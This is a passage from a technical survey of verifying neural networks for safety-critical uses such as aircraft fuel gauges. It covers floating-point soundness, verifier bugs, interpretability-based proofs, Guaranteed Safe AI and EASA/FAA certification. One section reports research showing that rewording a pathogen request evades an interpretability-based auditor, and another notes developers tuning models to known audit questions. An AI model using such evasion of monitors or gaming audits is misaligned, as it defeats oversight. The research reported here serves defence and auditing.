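Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets round each reading to the nearest grid point, so the advisory is right for the rounded encounter, which may differ from the real one. With angles in steps of 9°, rounding can change an intruder's bearing by 4.5°. At a distance of 8,000 feet, this shifts the intruder's apparent position by about 630 feet, more than the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

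A finer grid reduces the shift but takes more memory. If the network outputs scores, a Lipschitz constant can extend the guarantee without rounding. Suppose the best advisory at a grid point leads the next best by m, and the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. Then the network's advisory can't change within a distance m/K of that point. Where the two best scores are nearly equal, this distance is close to zero, so the analyst would have to verify those regions in some other way or store the table's answers for them.

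### From the analysed network to the one on board

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact numbers. A real computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in 64-bit arithmetic. Computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 1, but computing 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

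Processors that split a sum among parallel units may add the terms in different orders, even from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues conclude that a valid bound on the exact network may not hold for the deployed network.

Rounding usually makes only a tiny difference for a network trained in the normal way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a program that uses Lipschitz constants to certify that small changes to an image can't alter a network's answer. The program computes exactly, and earlier researchers had proved it correct for networks that also compute exactly. On three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for changes of size 0.000002 or less. A search around ordinary test images found none at the sizes usually used for these networks, which are between 0.141 and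 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at sizes up to about 0.009.

Murray could produce false certificates at the usual sizes by deliberately altering the weights, with little loss of accuracy. The certifier didn't detect this because it didn't check the rounding errors.

Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so strictly speaking the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, and increasing K doesn't solve the problem. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and separately proves a limit on how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the input range. The certificate has to allow for both. This made little difference on most of Murray's networks, and the check took milliseconds per input.

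The same allowance would work for the fuel gauge. If rounding can change its output by at most r, the analyst adds r to the error bound for the test results at the grid points and another r for the output in flight.

Quantisation usually makes a bigger difference. Developers often store weights with fewer digits after training so that a network will fit on a small computer. For example, storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits gives steps of about 0.008, so each weight can change by up to 0.004. A unit that adds up 64 inputs between 0 and 1 could then be wrong by up to about 0.25. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) argues that verification has to take this into account. The most direct way is to verify the quantised network, whose safety doesn't depend on how closely it matches the original. But according to *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic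 Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), most verification takes place on ordinary computers and servers, and the known ways of making the results hold on other hardware are too inefficient for practical use.

Mistakes can also enter when developers convert a network from one file format or program to another. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as a different rule for filling in the edges of an image, or an export tool that records only the operations from one particular run. The verifier may then prove a true statement about a different network. TorchLean avoids some of these conversions by running and verifying the network from a single definition, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. But the proof doesn't cover the fast routines that run on graphics processors.

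An error bound doesn't cover timing, and a correct steering command that arrives a second late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. For aircraft, a simpler program may be better, such as the C code that the tool ACETONE generates from a trained network and that is meant for certification. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) adapted the tool to multi-core processors by scheduling the calculations in advance, and analysed the longest time the code could take.

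Analysts can try to verify the finished code directly, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with 15 minutes for each. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. Most of the tools that made mistakes reported safe programs as unsafe, but one, PeSCo, reported unsafe programs as safe. Until these tools improve, engineers will probably have to allow for rounding and also test the aircraft's computer against the network they verified.

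### Bugs in the verifier

The verifier is itself a complicated program, and competitions for verifiers have recorded many wrong verdicts. These errors are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems verifiers are given.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which the answer is known in advance. In one design, the first layers compute

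t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

This equals t for every x between a and b, so the later layers receive the same number throughout the range. The network's output can't change there, however large and complicated those layers are.

Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 225 problems in which the network's answer never changes. Several verifiers wrongly reported violations, often because of small numerical tolerances. In a separate test on networks whose answers do change, the researchers found a bug that made one popular verifier report false proofs on questions where any one of several conditions would count as a violation. The developers have since fixed it. False proofs are more dangerous than false violations, because engineers can check a reported violation by rerunning it on the network.

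A proof certificate allows a similar check when the verifier reports that no violation exists. The verifier records each step of its proof, and a separate, simpler program checks them. For the earlier claim that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) stays below 0.6, the certificate would list the two cases, with the second unit on or off, and the equations that contradict f ≥ 0.6 in each. Finding the right cases and combinations of equations can take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic.

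Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe PICID, a verifier that produces such certificates in a standard format. An independent program, Carcara, checks them with exact arithmetic. On the early collision-avoidance networks, PICID reported proofs for 95 claims, and Carcara fully confirmed 94. The other proof had a gap, a step that PICID had marked as unproved. On a benchmark that caused more numerical problems, five of eight certificates were valid, two were invalid and one had a gap. In one case PICID had wrongly reported a claim as proved, and the gaps in its certificate showed which parts of the input range might be responsible.

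Certificates make verification slower. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier, proved 135 of the collision-avoidance claims, but only 58 of its proofs passed a check within the limits on time and memory. The certificates can also be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from the certificates, which reduced their size by 37% to 82% but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

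The checker could also contain a bug. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into the verifier Marabou uses rounded arithmetic, so it can introduce the same kind of rounding error it is supposed to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that avoids rounding problems and whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. But it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only for small networks. Another checker, Carcara, handles larger networks but has no machine-checked proof of correctness.

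PICID's certificates also don't cover its initial simplification of the problem, so an analyst has to check that step separately. And a certificate can't show that the developers gave the verifier the right network.

### Retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Even if the new network is more accurate on average, it may have a larger error in some part of the range. For this reason, Zakrzewski excludes networks that keep learning in flight.

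For a small network, developers can repeat the proof after each update. Sidrane and colleagues' calculation for the fuel gauge took about an hour and a half, which is practical for occasional updates but not for a network whose weights change every second. Comparing the new network with the old one may be easier. If the old gauge has a proved error of at most 120 kg, and developers also prove that the new gauge's output never differs from the old one's by more than 20 kg, the new gauge's error is at most 140 kg. Both proofs must cover the same range of inputs.

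Medical systems face more pressure to update because new patient data keep arriving. *Science of Safe AI* lists updating them as an unsolved problem even when the evidence is only statistical, because existing methods don't combine repeated retraining with rigorous evaluation.

A proof can also become outdated even if the weights stay the same. If mechanics fit a different type of pressure sensor, or a modification changes the shape of the tank, the old simulation no longer describes the aircraft.

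### An error budget for the fuel gauge

The gaps that concern numbers can go into an error budget, which adds up the largest possible error from each source. The gauge's total error has three parts:

(gauge reading − exact network output) + (exact network output − simulated mass) + (simulated mass − true mass)

The error has three parts. The first comes from the aircraft's computer. Zakrzewski's method bounds the second, which includes the effect of noise. The third is the error in the model of the tank, which no analysis of the network can limit.

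Suppose, for illustration, that the tank holds 10,000 kg, the network's Lipschitz constant is 200 kg per unit of sensor reading, and each of nine readings has up to 0.1 units of noise. The combined noise is at most 0.3 units, which adds 60 kg to the error bound. If the simulated readings may also be wrong by 0.05 units each, the bound grows by another 30 kg.

| Source of error | Illustrative limit | Basis |
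|---|---|---|
| Network compared with simulation, without noise | 120 kg | Proof |
| Sensor noise | 60 kg | Proof, given a measured limit on the noise |
| Errors in the simulated readings | 30 kg | Proof, given a measured limit on those errors |
| Rounding | 1 kg | Proof |
| Simulated mass compared with true mass | 150 kg | Tests on a real tank |
| Total | 361 kg | Proof and tests |

If the requirement is an error below 2%, or 200 kg, the network passes when the analyst compares it with the simulation alone, but the gauge as a whole doesn't. Proving a tighter bound on the network wouldn't be enough, because even a perfect match with the simulation would leave a total error of 241 kg. The engineers would need a better model of the tank or better sensors.

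They could get a smaller total by squaring the five figures, adding them and taking the square root, which gives about 203 kg. This is a common way to combine independent random errors, but it doesn't give a worst case. It would also mislead here because an error in the tank model is not random. A pump missing from the model causes the same error whenever fuel covers it.

Given the figures in the table, a reading of 5,000 kg means the tank contains at least 4,639 kg, provided the tests found the largest error in the tank model and the aircraft stays within the proved range.

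## Must a network be understood, or is a bound on its output enough?

Engineers can draw up the fuel gauge's error budget without knowing what any weight in its network means. Zakrzewski considers that sufficient, because a network that provably stays close enough to a trusted look-up table should be as certifiable as the table. Kurd and Kelly disagree. They think engineers can find and control a network's hazards only if its parts have a meaning.

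The two sides start from different problems. Zakrzewski's table exists before the network does, so engineers have already worked out what the function should be. Kurd and Kelly recommend networks only for problems that conventional software handles poorly, where nobody knows enough to write complete requirements and training has to supply the rest. Engineers then have no table to compare the network with, so they need something else to carry out the hazard analysis on.

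### Networks built from rules

Kurd and colleagues propose a hybrid network, which developers build from if-then rules, train on examples and then translate back into rules. Suppose the experts on a fuel system write that if two neighbouring pressure sensors disagree and the wings are level, one of the sensors has failed. A unit that outputs 1 when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive, and 0 otherwise, can carry out this rule. With a weight of 1 on each condition and a bias of −1.5, the sum is positive only when both conditions hold.

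Training may change the weights to 1.7 for the disagreement and 0.2 for level wings. The sum is then positive whenever the sensors disagree, so the extracted rule no longer includes the condition that the wings are level. An engineer who reads the rule can see that this is hazardous, because neighbouring sensors should disagree in a steep bank and the system would now reject a good sensor.

The safety lifecycle for these networks places hazard analysis before, during and after training. Engineers first list the hazards of the whole system and look for rules that could cause them. Training refines the rules and may add units for new rules. Between rounds of training, the engineers extract the rules, look for new hazards, and either correct a rule by hand or choose more examples to steer the network. They then consider what would happen if each rule lost, gained or reversed a condition, and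 build in limits that prevent the dangerous changes. Within those limits, the network can keep learning in service, which Zakrzewski's method doesn't allow.

The method works only where experts can state useful rules about the inputs, which is realistic for pressures and angles but not for pixels. Kurd and colleagues suggest that image filters could replace the rules in image processing, but a filter that picks out edges reveals much less about possible accidents than a rule about sensors does. They also describe safety arguments that the method could supply, but they report no system that a regulator approved because of those arguments.

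Another difficulty is that the aircraft runs the network, not the extracted rules. If the translation ignores small weights, the two will sometimes disagree, so an engineer who has checked the rules has checked a slightly different function. Someone still has to bound the difference between the rules and the network.

Another approach is to extract a program from the network and run that instead. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool analysed the network and produced Python code that did the same job. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof also depends on addition having an exact definition, which makes the example closer to Zakrzewski's problem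 than to Kurd and Kelly's.

### Known and unknown hazards

Engineers can use an error bound to check a requirement they have already defined. For example, if they have decided that a reading more than 2% too high is dangerous, a proof can settle whether the network ever produces one. A proof that it never does is strong evidence for Kurd and Kelly's goal G5, that the network never produces a hazardous output, and stronger than anyone could get by studying the weights by eye.

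Understanding helps more earlier, before anyone has written down the requirement. An engineer who learned that the gauge takes most of its estimate from one sensor would want to know what happens when that sensor ices up. A proof that assumes ordinary sensor noise wouldn't have led the engineer to ask this. The engineer can then use a verifier to answer the question by letting that sensor's reading vary over its full range.

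Winther and Fredriksen would rather leave safety to conventional equipment than rely on understanding a network or bounding its output. They consider formal verification of large networks impractical, and expect that forcing a network to be safe will limit what it can do. In one example, a network runs a car's adaptive cruise control while a separate system, using radar or lidar and simple logic, prevents collisions. If the network behaves oddly, the car brakes more often than it should, which is a problem of reliability rather than safety. The network can keep learning, because the safety case doesn't depend on it. Like a safety bag, this arrangement works best where simple equipment can detect danger without computing the right answer.

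### Proofs that use an explanation

Understanding might also make bounds easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

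There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so the simplest proof is to run the network on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each has one attention layer, which gives every input number a weight and mixes the numbers in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters, but a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, so the largest usually dominates the mixture. The layer then copies the mixture to the output.

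This explanation allows a much shorter proof. Because the layer mixes its inputs in this way, a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on more complicated ones. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only these, and assuming the worst about their order, took about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than before. This check proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The proof did not cover the other 4.7% of inputs, although the networks were right on nearly all of them.

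Even shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation and gave weaker guarantees. One with about 2^21 operations guaranteed only 70.2%, or 34.9% without a refinement that separates a quantity's average from its variation.

A wrong explanation can't make these proofs false. The program that calculates the guarantee allows for the worst behaviour of everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

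The saving has little practical value for networks this small, since a modern graphics processor can perform 140 trillion operations in well under a minute. It would matter more for longer inputs. By Gross and colleagues' formulas, increasing the input from four numbers to eight makes the exhaustive proof about 34 million times longer, but the proof from simple sequences only four times longer.

The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation didn't cover. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues replaced several of a network's matrices with simpler ones. Each replacement introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, which made the guarantee useless. Interval propagation and products of Lipschitz constants give loose bounds for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues knew how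 the network found the largest number, but not why its small irregularities didn't accumulate, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation for this.

### From hand-written proofs to larger models

Compact proofs have been more useful as tests of explanations than as safety guarantees. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how such networks work, but neither was enough to prove a useful accuracy guarantee. Using a fuller account, Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times faster than trying every input, though the speedup mattered little with only 14,400 possible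 pairs. For the remaining 55% of the networks, either the account was incomplete or the proof was too loose.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations in general, because a good score requires both accuracy and simplicity. But the researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model as a short list of features. If the description is wrong by at most ε before a layer with Lipschitz constant K, then after that layer it is wrong by at most

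Kε + e

where e is the new error from the layer itself. With K = 2 and e = 0.01 in every layer, the limit exceeds 10 after ten layers. The researchers tried the approach on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They got an informative bound for single layers, but none for the whole model.

Gross and colleagues had suggested estimating typical behaviour instead of proving a worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pursued a similar idea in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, working at the Alignment Research Center, which had funded the earlier project. Their method tracks the averages of the values through each layer, how the values vary together and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, whereas interval propagation tracks only a range. For the same amount of computing, it estimated a network's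 average output more accurately than random sampling did, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

The advantage grew for rarer events, which are the ones ordinary testing handles worst. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the results were estimates rather than proved limits, so a safety case could not yet use them in place of an error bound.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) still uses proof, but only on small circuits inside a transformer. A solver either confirms that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short, readable program on every input in a stated range, or returns an input on which they differ. This provides the check that Kurd and colleagues' rule extraction needs, but the method isn't meant for whole language models.

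All these proofs require a formula for the right answer. Researchers can therefore use them to grade an explanation of how a network finds the largest of four numbers, but not to show whether the explanation would help an engineer notice an unexpected hazard, which is what Kurd and Kelly wanted. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers haven't agreed on what it means to understand a network, or on whether to expect a single correct explanation when several fit the same behaviour.

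### Reading a language model through a stand-in

Large language models are far bigger than the networks that verifiers can handle, and no formula defines a good reply. Researchers often train a stand-in for one of a model's layers to learn what the model is doing. The stand-in reproduces the layer's activity using a small number of active features, and each feature has a label based on the texts that activate it.

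Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* how these labels can mislead. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens, so an auditor reading the labels would block it. After a small change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

They measured this effect in five families of models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change. When they replaced one word with a synonym, one kind of stand-in for GPT-2, an early language model, kept only about eight or nine of the 20 in its worst layer, while another kind kept about 16. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the first kind kept about two and the second about 11. The stand-ins don't account for all of the change, since even replacing one word altered the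 underlying model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff then used verification to bound the difference between a layer and its stand-in over a whole region of inputs. The bounds were larger in later layers, but so were the actual differences they found by searching, so loose bounds weren't the only cause. They cut the bound by about 90% for one GPT-2 stand-in by retraining it with verification in mind. Even so, they could prove survival under every change in the region for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

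These are the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models, but each covers a single layer. The verifiers couldn't follow a set of reworded sentences from the input through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff constructed a separate region of values at each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves related statements about attention, such as that the same inputs keep the most weight throughout a range of small changes. In both cases, researchers need a bound before they can trust what they read from the model.

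### What auditors can do with the weights

Auditors can use a model's weights without interpreting them or proving anything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reported that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models worked mainly from inputs and outputs. An auditor with only this access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, has to guess which ones matter, and can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

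With the weights, auditors can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They suggest protecting trade secrets with an interface that lets auditors run any analysis but not copy the weights.

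These methods make an auditor more likely to find a failure, but they can't prove that none exists. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Auditors can use it on any kind of model and repeat their tests easily, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor with the weights can still run ordinary tests. They differ mainly on when the extra access is worth its risks, a question that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open.

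### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful systems come with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

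The proofs about the fuel gauge have the same structure, with the simulation of the tank as the world model and the largest acceptable error as the specification. For a more general system, the verifier might not have to analyse the network. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a setup where the AI's outputs must pass a check before they affect the world. The size of the network then matters less, but the guarantee depends heavily on the world model.

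Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but that this proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

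A reader replied to Dickson that some of the proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is much more practical because the proof needs a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated body. But it doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. This is correct, and the fuel gauge has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses proofs that treat computer arithmetic as exact. That goes too far, at least for small networks, since Murray bounded the rounding errors separately with little extra work.

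Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. It might only set an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, and that bound can hold even if nobody can predict the temperature. The guarantee could also cover only a short period, with a monitor that detects departures from the model and a simpler controller ready to take over.

This answer is convincing for machinery whose physics is well understood by engineers. Zakrzewski did much the same by widening the limits on sensor noise to cover errors in the simulation. The answer is less convincing for a chatbot, whose effects depend on how people react. A reader commenting on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. Allowing for more possible reactions makes such a model safer to rely on, but if it allows for every reaction to every sentence, the verifier can't approve any reply.

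Some researchers hope that AI systems will learn the models themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a simpler version for a verifier to analyse. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model can predict accurately and still lead to unsafe decisions through errors in its observations, memory or planning. A proof based on a learned model would also need a bound on that model's error, and for human behaviour there is no reference function from which to calculate one.

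## Which roles do safety rules now allow neural networks?

Regulators can't wait for researchers to settle these questions, because companies already want to use neural networks in aircraft, cars and hospitals. In principle, aviation's rules now allow networks to do more than give advice. The rules mainly limit how much harm a failure could cause, whether a person or the network makes the final decision. In several American cities, networks already drive passengers with nobody at the wheel.

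### Authority and severity in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) describes four levels, with illustrative examples from a fuel system.

| AI level | What the system does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Recording trends in the sensor readings |
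| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Showing the crew the fuel mass |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Moving fuel between tanks while the crew watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Managing the fuel of an aircraft with no crew |

These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels, A to E, which depend on how bad a failure would be. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept no network that includes items at level A or B. It will also accept only networks that developers train in advance on examples with known answers.

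A network can have a low AI level but need a high assurance level, or the reverse. A fuel gauge that only displays a number is at AI level 1. But if it is the aircraft's only fuel gauge and a false reading could cause a crash, it might need assurance level A, and EASA would refuse it even though the crew makes every decision. A network that adjusted the cabin temperature under the crew's supervision would be at AI level 2, but its failure would do little harm, so EASA's guidance could allow it. An applicant cannot give a network a lower assurance level merely because it is one part of a larger system.

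EASA also relies less on human supervision than the old advisory restriction did. It warns in its 2026 paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It takes a similar approach to the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, where the treatment of a tool depends on whether its output is checked, not just on whether a person is present. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all of its output, but it has to meet a standard that matches the risk if people rely on unchecked output in safety-related work.

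### What a European applicant has to show

EASA created a legal route for neural networks in April 2022, after applicants had proposed them in recent certification projects. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs with features the existing rules don't cover. It supplements the rules for small aeroplanes and requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in EASA's concept paper on machine learning. The condition lists the remaining risk from the "AI black box" as something to manage, so opacity alone doesn't disqualify a network.

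EASA published the second issue of the concept paper in March 2024 and describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Three objectives are directly relevant to the choice between testing and proof: the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds (LM-04), check those bounds on test data (LM-14), and verify the trained network against its requirements (LM-10).

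A generalisation bound concerns only average performance, so the fuel gauge could satisfy LM-04 and still be dangerously wrong in some tank states. An error bound would be better evidence for LM-10, because the bound covers every permitted state.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that statistical tests alone can't meet EASA's objectives, and offer their Safety Nets as one alternative. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a looser practice for LM-04, in which applicants combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis, such as measures of a network's complexity or guarantees of robustness. EASA and the applicant must then negotiate how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

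EASA also wants evidence that there are no gaps in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension for each condition, and examining the data and the network's stability in each. The number of boxes grows quickly as conditions are added, as it does for the cells of Zakrzewski's grid. A test at one point in a box doesn't limit the error elsewhere in that box without a Lipschitz constant or some other proof.

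### From guidance to law

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The rules aim to keep aviation as safe as it is now, and they set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to individual parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The special condition and the concept paper therefore remained the practical route.

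The proposal is still cautious. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that it initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-related work, a position close to Kurd and Kelly's. EASA requires explanations that suit the user and the developer. Where full insight into a network isn't achievable, it expects additional safety measures, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The pilots' position would exclude a fuel gauge with a proved error bound if nobody could trace how it produced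 its readings, while EASA's would still let a developer argue for it.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper that would extend the guidance to AI level 3, including operations in which no person is present. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Andrew Mitchell, who heads training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve no systems at AI level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none until 2050 at level 3B, where nobody can override the system.

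The third issue may also relax the limit on severity. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes a "net safety benefit" that could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made flying safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. If the final guidance works this way, some functions now at level B could move to level C. The network's worst error would be no smaller, so accepting that error would have to be justified by the accidents the network prevents elsewhere.

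### The American cruise-altitude network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. When a design raises a new problem, the FAA and the applicant agree on a way to show that the design meets the existing rules (a "means of compliance") and record it in an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tried this with a network that recommends a cruising altitude. The compact network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. It is at assurance level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training, along with test results for its accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved the issue paper, which covers several technical standard orders, the agency's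 minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the company worked with the FAA for over a year. "It wasn't a new capability; the goal was to test the certification path itself," Ford said. Choosing level D made that path much easier. At that level, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing of source code to detailed design requirements, the steps that don't work for neural networks. The project therefore provides little evidence of how a network could pass at level C, and even less for level A.

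The old algorithm could have served as a reference function for an error bound, but Bezzecchi and colleagues mention only test results as evidence of performance. That seems proportionate, since a pilot can ignore the recommendation and would only use some extra fuel.

A regulator can approve a means of compliance without approving the product. Neither Ford's remarks nor the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom also works for Collins, shows that the network has entered service. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's paper of September 2026 describes guidance, research and proposed rules but mentions no approved network. The paper isn't a register of approvals, so this omission is only weak evidence that there were none.

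Other companies want to use neural networks for more than advice. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told the same panel that three functions in Joby's autonomous flight system use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Conventional methods handle the rest. In a demonstration, the aircraft stopped for an unexpected object on the taxiway without the pilot acting. The design Durand described resembles a safety bag, with hardware and software that detect a failing network, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode.

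### A joint standard for levels C and D

Europe and the United States usually rely on shared technical standards, as they do with DO-178C. Since 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been working on one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the same status and date on 2 October.

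The target date for the standard has already slipped. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. The presentation confirms that the first issue covers only networks that don't keep learning in service. It also confirms that the issue goes no higher than level C, so developers can't use it if the hazard assessment gives a stricter level. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the working group, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. These limits come from a draft and could still change.

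Zakrzewski is the European working group's secretary, but the group's page says that AI software has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This confuses training with the trained network, a mistake Zakrzewski criticized in the patent. The committee's presentation is closer to the patent, because it treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect.

The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and covers the finished network too little. Kurd and Kelly made the same objection to process-based safety cases. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to write requirements about a trained network's properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include how well the network agrees with the modelling data, how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions, and how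 completely the data cover the valid inputs.

White-box analysis would suit some of these requirements. The FAA's list includes sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a Lipschitz constant is a proved limit on that change. But expected error and confidence are statistical measures in the list, which does not specifically include the largest possible error.

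### Proof as evidence in aviation

Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, has set out how developers of ordinary software can use formal proof in place of some tests. It doesn't explain how to write requirements for a network that learned from examples, but it means that a regulator who accepts an error bound wouldn't be accepting a new kind of evidence.

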